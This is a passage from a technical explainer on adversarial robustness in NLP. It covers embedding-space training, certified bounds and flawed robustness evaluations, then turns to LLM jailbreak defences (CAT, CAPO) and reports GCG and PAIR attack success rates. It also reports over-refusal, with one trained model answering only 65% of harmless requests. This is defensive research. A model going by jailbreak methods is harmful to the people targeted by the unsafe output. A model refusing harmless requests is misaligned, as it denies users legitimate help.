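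Smoothness around an embedding covers insertions even less well than word swaps, because the sum $x+\delta$ only makes sense if the old and new texts have the same number of tokens. Even if we compare the texts position by position, a word inserted at the start pushes every later word one place along. In a 44-word item, all 44 positions then hold a different word, so the shift is about $1.48\sqrt{44} \approx 9.8$, although a reader may hardly notice the edit. Paraphrases rearrange the text even more. Some single-word swaps also change the number of tokens, because BERT splits rare or misspelt words into several fragments.

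### Stable wrong answers

A label-free penalty has another weakness at any radius, because it discourages changes in the output even when the output is wrong. The logistic classifier's penalty is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is the same for $p$ and $1-p$. With the earlier weights and radius, the penalty is 0.02 whether the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 or 0.2. The ordinary loss is 0.22 in the first case and 1.61 in the second, but it can't be computed for unlabelled text.

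The penalty can even make a mistake harder to undo. If the correct label has a probability of 0.4, lowering it to 0.2 reduces $p(1-p)$ from 0.24 to 0.16, so the penalty falls when the model becomes more confident in the wrong label. Raising the probability to 0.8 would reduce the penalty just as much, but the probability would have to pass 0.5, where the penalty is highest. On labelled texts, the ordinary loss normally outweighs this effect. Label-based training avoids it because its shifted embeddings keep the correct label.

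### What happens when the radius grows?

If the ball is too small, the obvious remedy is to enlarge it. Li and colleagues varied the radius for PGD and FreeLB. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Radius | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
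| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| No limit | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

PGD's accuracy under TextFooler doubles between 0.01 and 0.1 and then levels off, with no loss of clean accuracy. FreeLB also improves under TextFooler, but not under BERT-Attack.

The last two rows are identical because the search never reached a length of 1. Each ascent step adds at most the step size $\alpha$, so after $t$ steps

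$$\lVert\delta_t\rVert \le \lVert\delta_0\rVert + t\alpha$$

Without a limit, the number of steps determines how far the search can go.

It may seem odd that shifts shorter than 1 help against jumps of about 1.48 per word. The reason is that the search picks the worst direction, while a synonym's direction has little to do with the gradient. A rough estimate shows how much this matters. Suppose that the score is linear, that all 44 words of a news item matter equally, and that substitutes lie in random directions. A typical substitute then moves its word's embedding by only $1.48/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.053$ along the gradient, and the best of 50 by about 0.12. If the attacker makes 13 such swaps, the combined harm equals that of a worst-case shift of the whole text with length

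$$\frac{13 \times 0.12}{\sqrt{44}} \approx 0.24$$

A radius of 0.01 is far below this value and a radius of 1 is well above it, which roughly agrees with the table. But a larger radius also strengthens the training pressure, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

The protection appears to stop near the edge of the region used in training. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT with ten ascent steps of size 0.01, then ran gradient attacks with different numbers of steps on the same training texts. Accuracy stayed high up to about ten steps and fell sharply beyond that. With their starting noise of 0.02, ten steps can move the embeddings by at most about 0.12.

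### FreeLB++ and its cost

Li and colleagues used this finding to build FreeLB++, a version of FreeLB that drops the limit and takes more ascent steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. On AG News, it has the benchmark's highest accuracy under TextFooler (51.5%), but its accuracy under BERT-Attack is 41.8%, slightly lower than ordinary FreeLB's.

Clean accuracy was highest with 5 steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at about 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD without a limit. By the earlier count of passes, FreeLB++ with 30 steps needs about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. Measured times are lower. In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on MR for seven epochs with several defences. FreeLB++, the embedding method, took about 13 times as long as ordinary training. A2T, which uses the word search that the embedding method was supposed to replace,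 took about 9 times as long, including the time to generate its altered texts.

Later studies only partly confirm the gain in robustness. The table gives percentage accuracy under TextFooler. *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested FreeLB++ with and without extra limits on the attack. Zhu and Rao used FreeLB with a radius of 1 and ten steps.

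| Study | Dataset and model | Extra limits on the attack | Ordinary training | Larger search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | AG News, BERT | yes | 19.1 | 51.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | AG News, BERT | yes | 23.9 | 47.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | AG News, BERT | no | 14.2 | 28.2 |
| Zhu and Rao | AG News, DeBERTa | no | 12.6 | 26.0 |
| Li and colleagues | IMDB, BERT | yes | 10.3 | 45.3 |
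| Xu and colleagues | IMDB, BERT | yes | 26.9 | 48.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | IMDB, BERT | no | 8.5 | 15.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | SST-2, BERT | yes | 19.9 | 33.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | SST-2, BERT | no | 11.8 | 13.3 |
| Zhu and Rao | SST-2, BERT | no | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| Formento and colleagues | MR, BERT | yes | 13.8 | 16.4 |

The gain is large on AG News and IMDB when the attack is limited. Removing the limits shrinks it by about 40% on AG News and two thirds on IMDB, and almost eliminates it on SST-2. Xu and colleagues also found that PGD slightly outperformed FreeLB++ on AG News under the limited TextFooler attack (50.0% against 47.6%). Several of them had worked on the original benchmark, so their results are not a fully independent check.

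Training with too many steps makes the model less robust. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the shifted embeddings become too unlike the original text. Formento and colleagues, who also found the loss of robustness, give an example. They ran FreeLB++'s search for about 30 very large steps on a news item about Tiger Woods and mapped each shifted embedding back to a word. "Already lost out on the majors" became "strong lost partners love the majors".

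A ball large enough to include a word's synonym can also include a word with the opposite meaning. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with "good" at $(0,0)$, its synonym "great" at $(3,3)$ and "bad" at $(2,1)$. A ball around "good" must have a radius of at least 4.24 to include "great". "Bad" is only 2.24 away, so the ball includes it too, and training then pushes the model to treat "good" and "bad" alike.

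### Training over the region between synonyms

A different response is to change the region's shape. The convex hull of a set of words is the set of all weighted averages of their embeddings. For "good" and "great" it is the straight line between the two points, which misses "bad". Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, search this region with a method called ASCC. For word $i$ with possible substitutes $s_{i1}, s_{i2}, \dots$ (including the word itself), the shifted embedding is

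$$\hat v_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

The search adjusts the weights $w_{ij}$ by gradient steps to increase the KL divergence between the outputs for the original and shifted text, minus a penalty for spreading weight over many words. The penalty keeps the search closer to real words. In one ablation, adding it raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%. ASCC uses the label only in the ordinary loss, so it is in effect VAT with the ball replaced by a region built from synonyms.

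This change of shape greatly improves accuracy under attack. Dong and colleagues tested LSTM classifiers on IMDB with a genetic attack, which evolves a population of rewrites. Accuracy was 1.0% with ordinary training, 20.1% with label-based training in a ball and 79.0% with ASCC.

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces DNE, which starts from random weights for mixing a word's embedding with those of its synonyms. It then takes gradient steps towards higher loss on the correct label and trains on every point along the way. At prediction time, DNE averages the outputs for several random mixtures around each word it receives. If an attacker has replaced "good" with "great", those mixtures use the synonyms of "great", some of which may not be synonyms of "good". The training region therefore also includes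 synonyms of synonyms. In an ablation on IMDB, accuracy under a genetic attack fell from 75.4% to 30.4% without the synonyms of synonyms. It fell to 40.8% without the gradient search, so covering the right region was not enough by itself.

Both methods need a list of synonyms in advance, and the attacker may use a different one. Li and colleagues tested both methods and SAFER on BERT, with and without access to the attacker's list. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent.

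| Defence | TextFooler, same list | TextFooler, other list | TextBugger, same list | TextBugger, other list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 28.2 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 55.4 | 41.2 |

Ordinary BERT scores 19.1% under TextFooler in this benchmark. DNE's gain over that baseline falls from 25.8 to 9.6 points with another list, and ASCC's falls from 19.9 to 9.1. Ordinary FreeLB, which needs no list, scores 31.6%, a gain of 12.5 points.

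The two lists were fairly similar. For the words in both, the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. But the attacker could choose from 50 substitutes per word, while the original DNE used eight neighbours. If the defender's list was that short, it contained only about 6 of the attacker's 50 options. Other sources of substitutes overlap less. Formento and colleagues compared four of them in pairs and found that, on average, only 1.6% to 10.4% of a word's substitutes appeared in both.

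SemRoDe's own defence is much less affected by a change in the list of substitute words. It runs a word-substitution attack once on about a tenth of the training texts, then penalises the distance between the average internal features of the original texts and those of the altered ones. With BERT on MR, accuracy under TextFooler was 39.0% after training on TextFooler's own substitutes and 38.2% after training on those of PWWS, although the two sources share only 1.6% of their substitutes. The process took about 3.4 times as long as ordinary training. Because SemRoDe generates actual attack texts, it is a less compute-intensive form of full adversarial training rather than a smoothness penalty on embeddings.

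Another approach is to move synonyms closer together instead of enlarging the region around each embedding. Yang and colleagues add a loss that pulls each word's embedding towards its synonyms and pushes it away from randomly chosen words until those words are at least 70% of the original average distance away. On IMDB, an LSTM trained this way classified 79.0% of reviews correctly under the PWWS attack, compared with 74.2% for one trained with ASCC and 0.2% for an ordinary LSTM. Clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 87.2%. The method adds little training time, but it also relies on a synonym list chosen in advance.

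### What would a guarantee need?

A guarantee has to cover every allowed change at once, not only those that a particular attack finds. Suppose that moving the input by a distance $r$ changes each label's score by at most $Lr$, where $L$ is a number called the Lipschitz constant. Let $m$ be the margin, the lead of the top score over the next one. In the worst case, the top score falls by $Lr$ and a rival rises by $Lr$, so the lead after the shift is at least

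$$m - 2Lr$$

This is positive, and the label is safe, whenever

$$r < \frac{m}{2L}$$

With $m = 2$ and $L = 5$, shifts shorter than 0.2 cannot change the label. In a two-label classifier, a margin of 2 means 88% confidence. The average distance between two words in BERT-base is more than seven times the safe distance. To guarantee that one average swap leaves the label unchanged, the model would need a margin of 14.8 or an $L$ below 0.68. For 20 swaps, about the number the benchmark allows in an IMDB review, $L$ would have to be below 0.15. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not help, because it multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by ten.

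A smoothness penalty does not provide such an $L$. Suppose that in one direction from a training text the margin stays at 2 up to a distance of 0.01, then falls in a straight line to $-2$ at a distance of 0.02. A penalty with a radius of 0.01 is zero in that direction, yet the label flips at 0.015 and $L$ is at least 200. The search may also miss the worst shift inside the ball, so the computed penalty is only a lower limit on the true maximum, while a guarantee needs an upper limit. Training also lowers only the average penalty over the training texts, so the margin can still change steeply around individual texts, and there is no guarantee for new ones.

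### Methods that compute a guarantee

Interval bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) applies it to synonym swaps. The method starts from the smallest axis-aligned box that contains all of a word's substitutes and carries the limits through the network layer by layer. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no allowed swap can change the prediction.

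The limits are safe but often loose. For "good" at $(0,0)$ and "great" at $(3,3)$, the box lets each number range from 0 to 3 independently, so it also contains "bad" at $(2,1)$. Suppose the first layer computes $2u_1 - u_2$. On the line between the two synonyms, the result lies between 0 and 3, but the interval method gives limits of $-3$ and 6. The next layer starts from these wider limits. Training can keep them narrow, but this lowers clean accuracy. The convolutional network in the earlier example reached only 81.7% on clean IMDB reviews. Yang and colleagues left the method out of their BERT experiments because the limits become too loose for such a model.

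In some recurrent models, how far the state can move depends on a single number. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) studies a linear classifier that updates its state by $x_t = Ax_{t-1} + Bu_t$ for each token embedding $u_t$. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are single positive numbers and each embedding may shift by 0.01. With $A = 0.9$ and $B = 1$, the state can never move by more than $0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.1$, however long the text. With $A = 1.1$, it can move by about 1,378 after 100 tokens, which is too large for a useful guarantee. A penalty that keeps the size of $A$ below 1 raised the share of certified toxic-comment examples from 41% to 59%.

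More precise methods exist for transformers, but they cover small radii. Zhang and colleagues certified 95 of 100 SST-2 predictions by BERT-tiny when every number in the embeddings could change by up to 0.002. Their calculation relies partly on a sampled estimate of the approximation error, with a safety factor. Even the closest two tokens are 15 times that radius apart, and Zhang and colleagues say their guarantee covers continuous shifts, not word substitutions.

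Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and predicts the label with the most votes. SAFER makes the copies by swapping in random synonyms, so its guarantee only covers the list it uses. RanMASK hides random words instead and needs no list. Suppose that it shows the model 4 words of a 44-word news item at a time, and that an attacker has changed $d$ words. The share of copies that contain none of the changed words is

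$$\frac{\binom{44-d}{4}}{\binom{44}{4}}$$

Those copies get the same votes as before. For $d = 2$ their share is 82%, so at most 18% of the votes can change, and a label that had more than 68% of them is certain to win. For $d = 13$ their share is only 23%, and even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee, because its limit is 6 changed words. In practice the vote shares are estimated from a finite sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and each prediction takes many forward passes.

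The margin bound can also cover insertions if distance is counted in character edits (insertions, deletions and replacements). Certificates of this kind appeared in 2025 for convolutional classifiers. If one edit changes each score by at most 0.5, no single edit can change the label when the margin is 2, but two edits might.

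## Do the tests overstate the robustness?

Some tests overstate robustness two- or threefold, because the defence makes the attack's search fail without fixing the model's mistakes. PGD and FreeLB passed a check for this problem, so their modest gains appear to be real. Other tests understate robustness, because they count rewrites that change the meaning of the text as successful attacks.

### Three meanings of robustness

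Researchers use "robustness" to mean accuracy on new texts, accuracy on a fixed set of hard texts, or resistance to an attacker who queries the model being tested. A gain in one is weak evidence of a gain in another.

SMART's results on adversarial NLI, for example, are accuracies on a fixed set of examples. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) describe how they built the set in *Adversarial NLI*. They gave writers a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and asked for a sentence that deserved the label but that a model would misclassify. The writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt, and other people checked the sentences it misclassified. One passage contrasts melee weapons, used hand to hand, with ranged weapons. The model wrongly labelled "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" as implied by the passage.

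Examples in the Adversarial Natural Language Inference (ANLI) dataset test reasoning with new sentences rather than small edits to old ones. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) therefore sorts the development examples by the type of inference they require.

The writers tried to fool BERT-large in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the next two. The test set contains only sentences that fooled those models, so BERT-large scores 0% on the first round by design. A RoBERTa model trained on the same two datasets scores 47.6% on that round without any defence. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for RoBERTa-large, trained on adversarial NLI and three other datasets.

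| Training method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 |
| SMART | 72.4 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 57.1 |

SMART's reported overall gain is 3.4 points, but the ordinary model's overall score doesn't match its scores by round. Weighting those scores by the number of test pairs in each round (1,000, 1,000 and 1,200) gives an average of 55.0%, so the true gain may be only about 2 points.

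More importantly, nobody wrote new sentences to fool the SMART model. Nie and colleagues did test models against live writers while collecting the data. Verified errors fell from 18.3% of examples in the first round to 8.1% in the second, when the writers faced a stronger model. Repeating that test on models trained with and without SMART would show whether SMART makes a model harder to fool.

### How a defence can disrupt the search

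Greedy attacks choose words by measuring small changes in the model's probabilities. Suppose a two-label model scores the correct label 3.5 higher than the other label, which gives the correct label a probability of 97.1%. Deleting one word cuts the lead to 3.0 and the probability to 95.3%, while deleting another cuts them to 3.4 and 96.8%. The attack starts with the word whose deletion lowers the probability more.

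Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the label the model picks for any text, but it raises the leads to 35, 30 and 34. All three probabilities are then within $10^{-12}$ of 1, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1, so the attack can no longer use them to identify which word matters. Dividing the scores by a huge number causes a similar problem, because every probability is then so close to one half that rounding removes most of the differences.

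In a two-label model, the probability rises whenever the lead rises, so rescaling can change the ranking of words only through rounding. With more labels, rescaling can change the ranking even in exact arithmetic, because the probability depends on several leads at once.

Voting hides the changes in another way. Suppose a defence classifies 100 randomly altered copies of a text, and a swap lowers the correct label's average probability from 95% to 80%. If the defence still gives every copy that label, the label's share of the votes stays at 100%. The attack therefore detects no progress and abandons the word.

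Li and colleagues compared the two ways of combining the copies for SAFER and RanMASK on AG News. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent.

| Defence | Summed scores | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9 | 47.9 |

Ordinary BERT scores 19.1%, so RanMASK with 5% of the words hidden is hardly better than no defence when the attacker sees summed scores. Yet it appears to be among the best defences when the attacker sees votes. Li and colleagues recommend summed scores for comparing defences.

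Voting may still help in practice, since an attacker who sees only votes has less information. But an attacker with a copy of the model could use summed scores to search for adversarial texts, then submit them to the voting system. Voting and summing usually pick the same label, so many of those texts would probably succeed.

### A temperature check

Extreme confidence can arise by accident, as Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found. Their check uses a temperature $T$, a number that divides the scores before the softmax:

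1. Run the model on clean, labelled validation texts and collect its scores.
2. Find the temperature at which the probabilities best fit the labels:

$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\log P(y_i \mid x_i; T)$$

3. Divide the model's scores by $T_a$ and run the attack on the result.
4. Test the texts that the attack finds on the original model.

Dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes which one is highest, so any adversarial text that works against the rescaled model also works against the original.

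The table gives results for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, in per cent. Confidence is the average probability of the predicted label on clean texts.

| Model | Confidence | Under TextFooler, unadjusted | Under TextFooler, after the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 97.1 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary, scores enlarged afterwards | 99.98 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 99.96 | 47.2 | 18.8 |
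| PGD | 97.6 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 99.96 | 58.0 | 17.7 |

The second model is the first with larger scores, so the two models give any text the same label. Yet TextFooler's word rankings for them had an average correlation of only 0.29, where 1 means the same order. On AG News, enlarging the scores raised measured accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%, far above the 51.5% that FreeLB++ reached in the benchmark of Li and colleagues.

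Some training code rescales every gradient to length 1 before updating the weights, which can accidentally make a model overconfident. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence of one defence, DDi-AT, to this step. Without it, the model's confidence returned to about 97%.

PGD and FreeLB without normalised gradients passed the check. PGD's gains over ordinary training were small, at 2.1 points under TextFooler and 6.3 under PWWS, but recalibration barely changed them, so they don't come from extreme confidence.

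Very flat scores need a stronger version of the check. Raina and colleagues flattened one model's scores until its average confidence was 50.00007%, and the usual fitting procedure failed to restore it to a normal level. They then searched for the temperature that gave the lowest accuracy under attack on validation texts. At that temperature, the model's accuracy under TextFooler fell from 21.0% to 17.8%, the same as the ordinary model's. Flat scores can overstate robustness much more when there are more labels, as on AG News, where they raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 59.2%.

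Testing a model on attack texts made for another model is a poor substitute for recalibrating it. DDi-AT's accuracy was 52.5% on texts that TextFooler generated against the ordinary model, compared with 56.5% when TextFooler attacked DDi-AT directly. After recalibration, its accuracy under attack was 18.4%.

### Could VAT cause the same problem?

Raina and colleagues did not test VAT or SMART, but there is reason to do so, because a model can lower the penalty just by becoming more confident. For the earlier logistic classifier with weights $(3,4)$ and radius 0.1, the penalty is about 0.0012 at $p = 0.99$. Doubling the weights raises $p$ to about 0.9999 and lowers the penalty to 0.00005, without changing the label of any input.

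Training can therefore lower the penalty on easy texts by inflating the scores, without correcting any mistakes. Near the decision boundary, however, inflating the scores raises the penalty. At $p = 0.5$, doubling the weights raises it from 0.031 to 0.125. The net effect depends on how many texts lie near the boundary, so finding it for a network such as BERT requires running the check.

### Label smoothing, flooding and temperature scaling

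Label smoothing makes a model less confident, but not nearly enough to produce the flat scores that disrupt the search. With two labels and $\alpha = 0.45$, the target probability for the correct label is 77.5%, and at that level changing a word still clearly changes the score. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain the gains under TextFooler on two-label tasks.

The Yelp results strengthen the suspicion that the larger gains against gradient-based attacks come mostly from making gradients less useful to the attacker. Yang and colleagues found that smoothing cut SemAttack's success rate on Yelp from 93.6% to 36.2%, but TextFooler's only from 99.3% to 92.9%. Smoothing did make SST-2 texts slightly harder to attack with TextFooler, since the successful rewrites were slightly less fluent and less similar to the originals.

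Flooding-X also discourages extreme confidence. If the training loss stays near 0.1, the typical probability of the correct label is about 90%, so a temperature check would probably change its results little. The greater problem is that other researchers have largely failed to reproduce the gains. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* cites Zhu and Rao, who also found flooding ineffective.

Training-time temperature scaling is the most doubtful case. Raina and colleagues proposed it in 2024 as a genuine defence, and Wang and Lin adopted it in 2025 and added a variant. The variant uses the temperature

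$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. With two labels the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature only varies between 10 and 10.35. This is almost the same as a fixed temperature of 10, and the results are similar too.

A model trained with its scores divided by a temperature of 10 can become extremely confident if that division is dropped after training. Raina and colleagues measured the wider gaps between scores that high training temperatures produce, but the main text of Wang and Lin's paper doesn't describe a temperature check.

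Both papers trained RoBERTa on the same film-review sentences with a temperature of 10. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.8% to 42.4% in Wang and Lin's tests, but only from 17.0% to 22.0% in those of Raina and colleagues, who recalibrated the model before attacking it. The ordinary models' accuracy under attack also differed by 10 points, so the set-ups were not identical. Still, the difference between gains of 36 and 5 points suggests that most of Wang and Lin's improvement comes from disrupting the attack's search.

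A smaller gain remains after recalibration. On Rotten Tomatoes, a training temperature of 200 raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% and lowered its clean accuracy by one point. On the full AG News training set, however, a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%, though it helped when Raina and colleagues used only 10,000 training texts.

### Do the attacks overstate the weakness?

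When an attack changes the meaning of a text, a change in the model's prediction isn't necessarily a mistake. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked people whether individual substitutions preserved the meaning. The raters saw 100 substitutions per attack in context and answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "Somewhat Agree".

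| Attack | Average rating | Substitutions rated above 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every substitution is valid. If a share $q$ of the substitutions is valid, and a share $p(i)$ of the attacks changes $i$ words, the estimated share of valid attacks is

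$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

With $q = 0.24$, for example, an attack that changes three words has a 1.4% chance of being valid. Across the four attack methods, the researchers estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning.

This estimate treats substitutions as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this assumption probably makes the estimate too high, because people notice several changes more readily than one. But valid substitutions may cluster in certain texts, which would make the estimate too low. In the extreme case where 24% of the texts had only valid substitutions and the rest had none, 24% of the attacks would be valid.

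A change in meaning also doesn't always change the correct label. A sports story can still be a sports story after a substitution garbles one of its details, and a model that then labels it "business" has made a mistake. This may be why the judges recruited by Jin and colleagues gave most altered film reviews the same label as the originals.

Hauser and colleagues also found a flaw in how TextFooler checks similarity. TextFooler compares each new version with the previous one, so a text can drift far from the original in small steps. When they compared every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate against ordinary BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Stricter similarity limits for both words and sentences lowered the rates to 7.5% and 11.1%. Much of the weakness that defences appear to repair may therefore come from lenient attack settings.

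Their own defence has the opposite problem. It trains the model on random synonym swaps, then adds up the model's scores for eight randomly altered copies of each text. They report that TextFooler succeeds only 3.9% of the time on AG News. However, they ran the attack on the model without the copies, and used the copies only to classify the finished attack texts. They acknowledge that a real attacker would query the whole system.

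SAFER, which also combines predictions over random synonym swaps, was given the harder test. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, TextFooler queried the full ensemble and succeeded in 50.3% of its attempts, even though the defender knew the attacker's synonym list. The two tests differ in attack limits and training, but the gap suggests how much a test can overstate robustness when the attacker can't adapt to the defence.

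### Controls for a fair test

Many studies run whatever attacks their software library provides. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* notes that TextAttack contains only attacks from before 2021, and that OpenAttack, another common library, stops at 2020. A defence that withstands them may fail against a newer method or one designed for that defence. A fair test therefore needs several controls:

- The attacker queries the complete system, including any filters or altered copies. If the system is random, researchers classify each finished attack text several times.
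- Researchers recalibrate the model's confidence before the attack. This takes only clean validation texts and one fitted number. If the confidence stays extreme, they search for the temperature that most helps the attacker.
- For a voting defence, the attacker uses summed scores. If the real system would reveal only labels, researchers add an attack designed for that situation.
- Researchers fix the limits on synonyms, changed words, similarity and queries in advance, and measure similarity from the original text. The defender doesn't see the attacker's synonym list. Results for several query limits show whether a defence prevents attacks or only delays them.
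- People label a sample of the successful rewrites without knowing the original label. Researchers then report how many rewrites keep that label.
- Each text counts as robust only if it survives every attack. If two attacks each fool half of the texts, the share that survives both could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, and averaging the two results would hide this.

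## Does the approach carry over to large language models?

Training on shifted embeddings also makes large language models (LLMs) harder to attack, and takes roughly 10 to 36 times fewer GPU-hours than training on prompts found by a search. But it often makes the models refuse harmless requests, and protects them less well against rewritten prompts. The LLM method most similar to VAT's penalty is consistency training, which compares a model's answers to two real prompts, so it needs a supply of altered prompts.

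### From one label to a whole answer

An LLM writes one token at a time. The probability of an answer $y$ with $m$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens there are more than $10^{89}$ possible answers of 20 tokens, so nobody can compare two output distributions answer by answer. The KL divergence still works, because it splits into a sum over tokens. If $P$ and $Q$ are the model's distributions for the original and the altered prompt, and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$, then

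$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid y_{<i})\,\Vert\,Q(\cdot\mid y_{<i})\big)\right]$$

One can sample an answer and add up the KL divergence between the model's original and changed predictions at each token. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* also measures robustness token by token, but uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, whereas a single very improbable token can make the KL divergence very large.

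An average over tokens can hide the change that matters most. Suppose a model begins its answer with a refusal 99% of the time on the original prompt and 1% of the time on the altered prompt, and nothing else changes. The divergence at the first token is about 4.5, but the average over a 200-token answer is only about 0.02.

The harm is also different for large language models, where a jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Some attacks, such as GCG, add a suffix found by a gradient-guided search. Others, such as PAIR, use another LLM to rewrite the request. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, usually as judged by another model. Sampling complicates this measure because a prompt that gets an unsafe answer 2% of the time has about an 18% chance of getting at least one in ten tries.

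A model that refuses every request is perfectly stable but useless, so studies of LLMs also measure over-refusal, or how often a model refuses harmless requests.

### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, adapted embedding-space training to this setting. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The search shifts every token's embedding by at most $\varepsilon$ to make the harmful answer as likely as possible:

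$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\; \log p(\hat y \mid x+\delta)$$

Their method CAT (continuous adversarial training) then minimises

$$-\log p(y \mid x+\delta^*) \;+\; \log p(\hat y \mid x+\delta^*) \;-\; \log p(y_u \mid x_u)$$

averaged over the training data, with weights on the three terms. The first term pulls the model towards the safe answer and the second pushes it away from the harmful one. The third protects ordinary usefulness by training on normal requests $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$. CAT uses seven such examples for each harmful request.

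The second term can fall without limit. Cutting the harmful answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% has a tiny practical benefit, but it lowers the loss by 4.6, as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%. In early experiments, models with extreme values of this term stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore make the first two terms nearly flat beyond a threshold.

CAT uses a perturbation radius of 5% of the average embedding length for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and 7.5% for Zephyr-7B, compared with about 2% per word for VAT on IMDB in 2016. It also gives each token its own limit, so the perturbation allowed per token does not shrink as the prompt gets longer. The search for the perturbation takes ten ascent steps.

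A second method, CAPO, does without the normal requests. It measures how far training has moved the model from the original model $p_0$:

$$h = \log\frac{p(y\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the loss is lowest at $h = 2$. At that point the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one, under the shift, are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the original model's odds without it. Since the target is finite, training has no reason to push the probabilities to extremes. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the square, which would reverse the aim.)

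The table shows results on 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests, in per cent.

| Model | Training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | Ordinary | 25.0 | 40.0 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5.0 | 40.0 | 65.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemma-2B | Ordinary | 70.0 | 27.5 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5.0 | 15.0 | 100.0 |
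| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 12.5 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 87.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5 | 77.5 | 100.0 |

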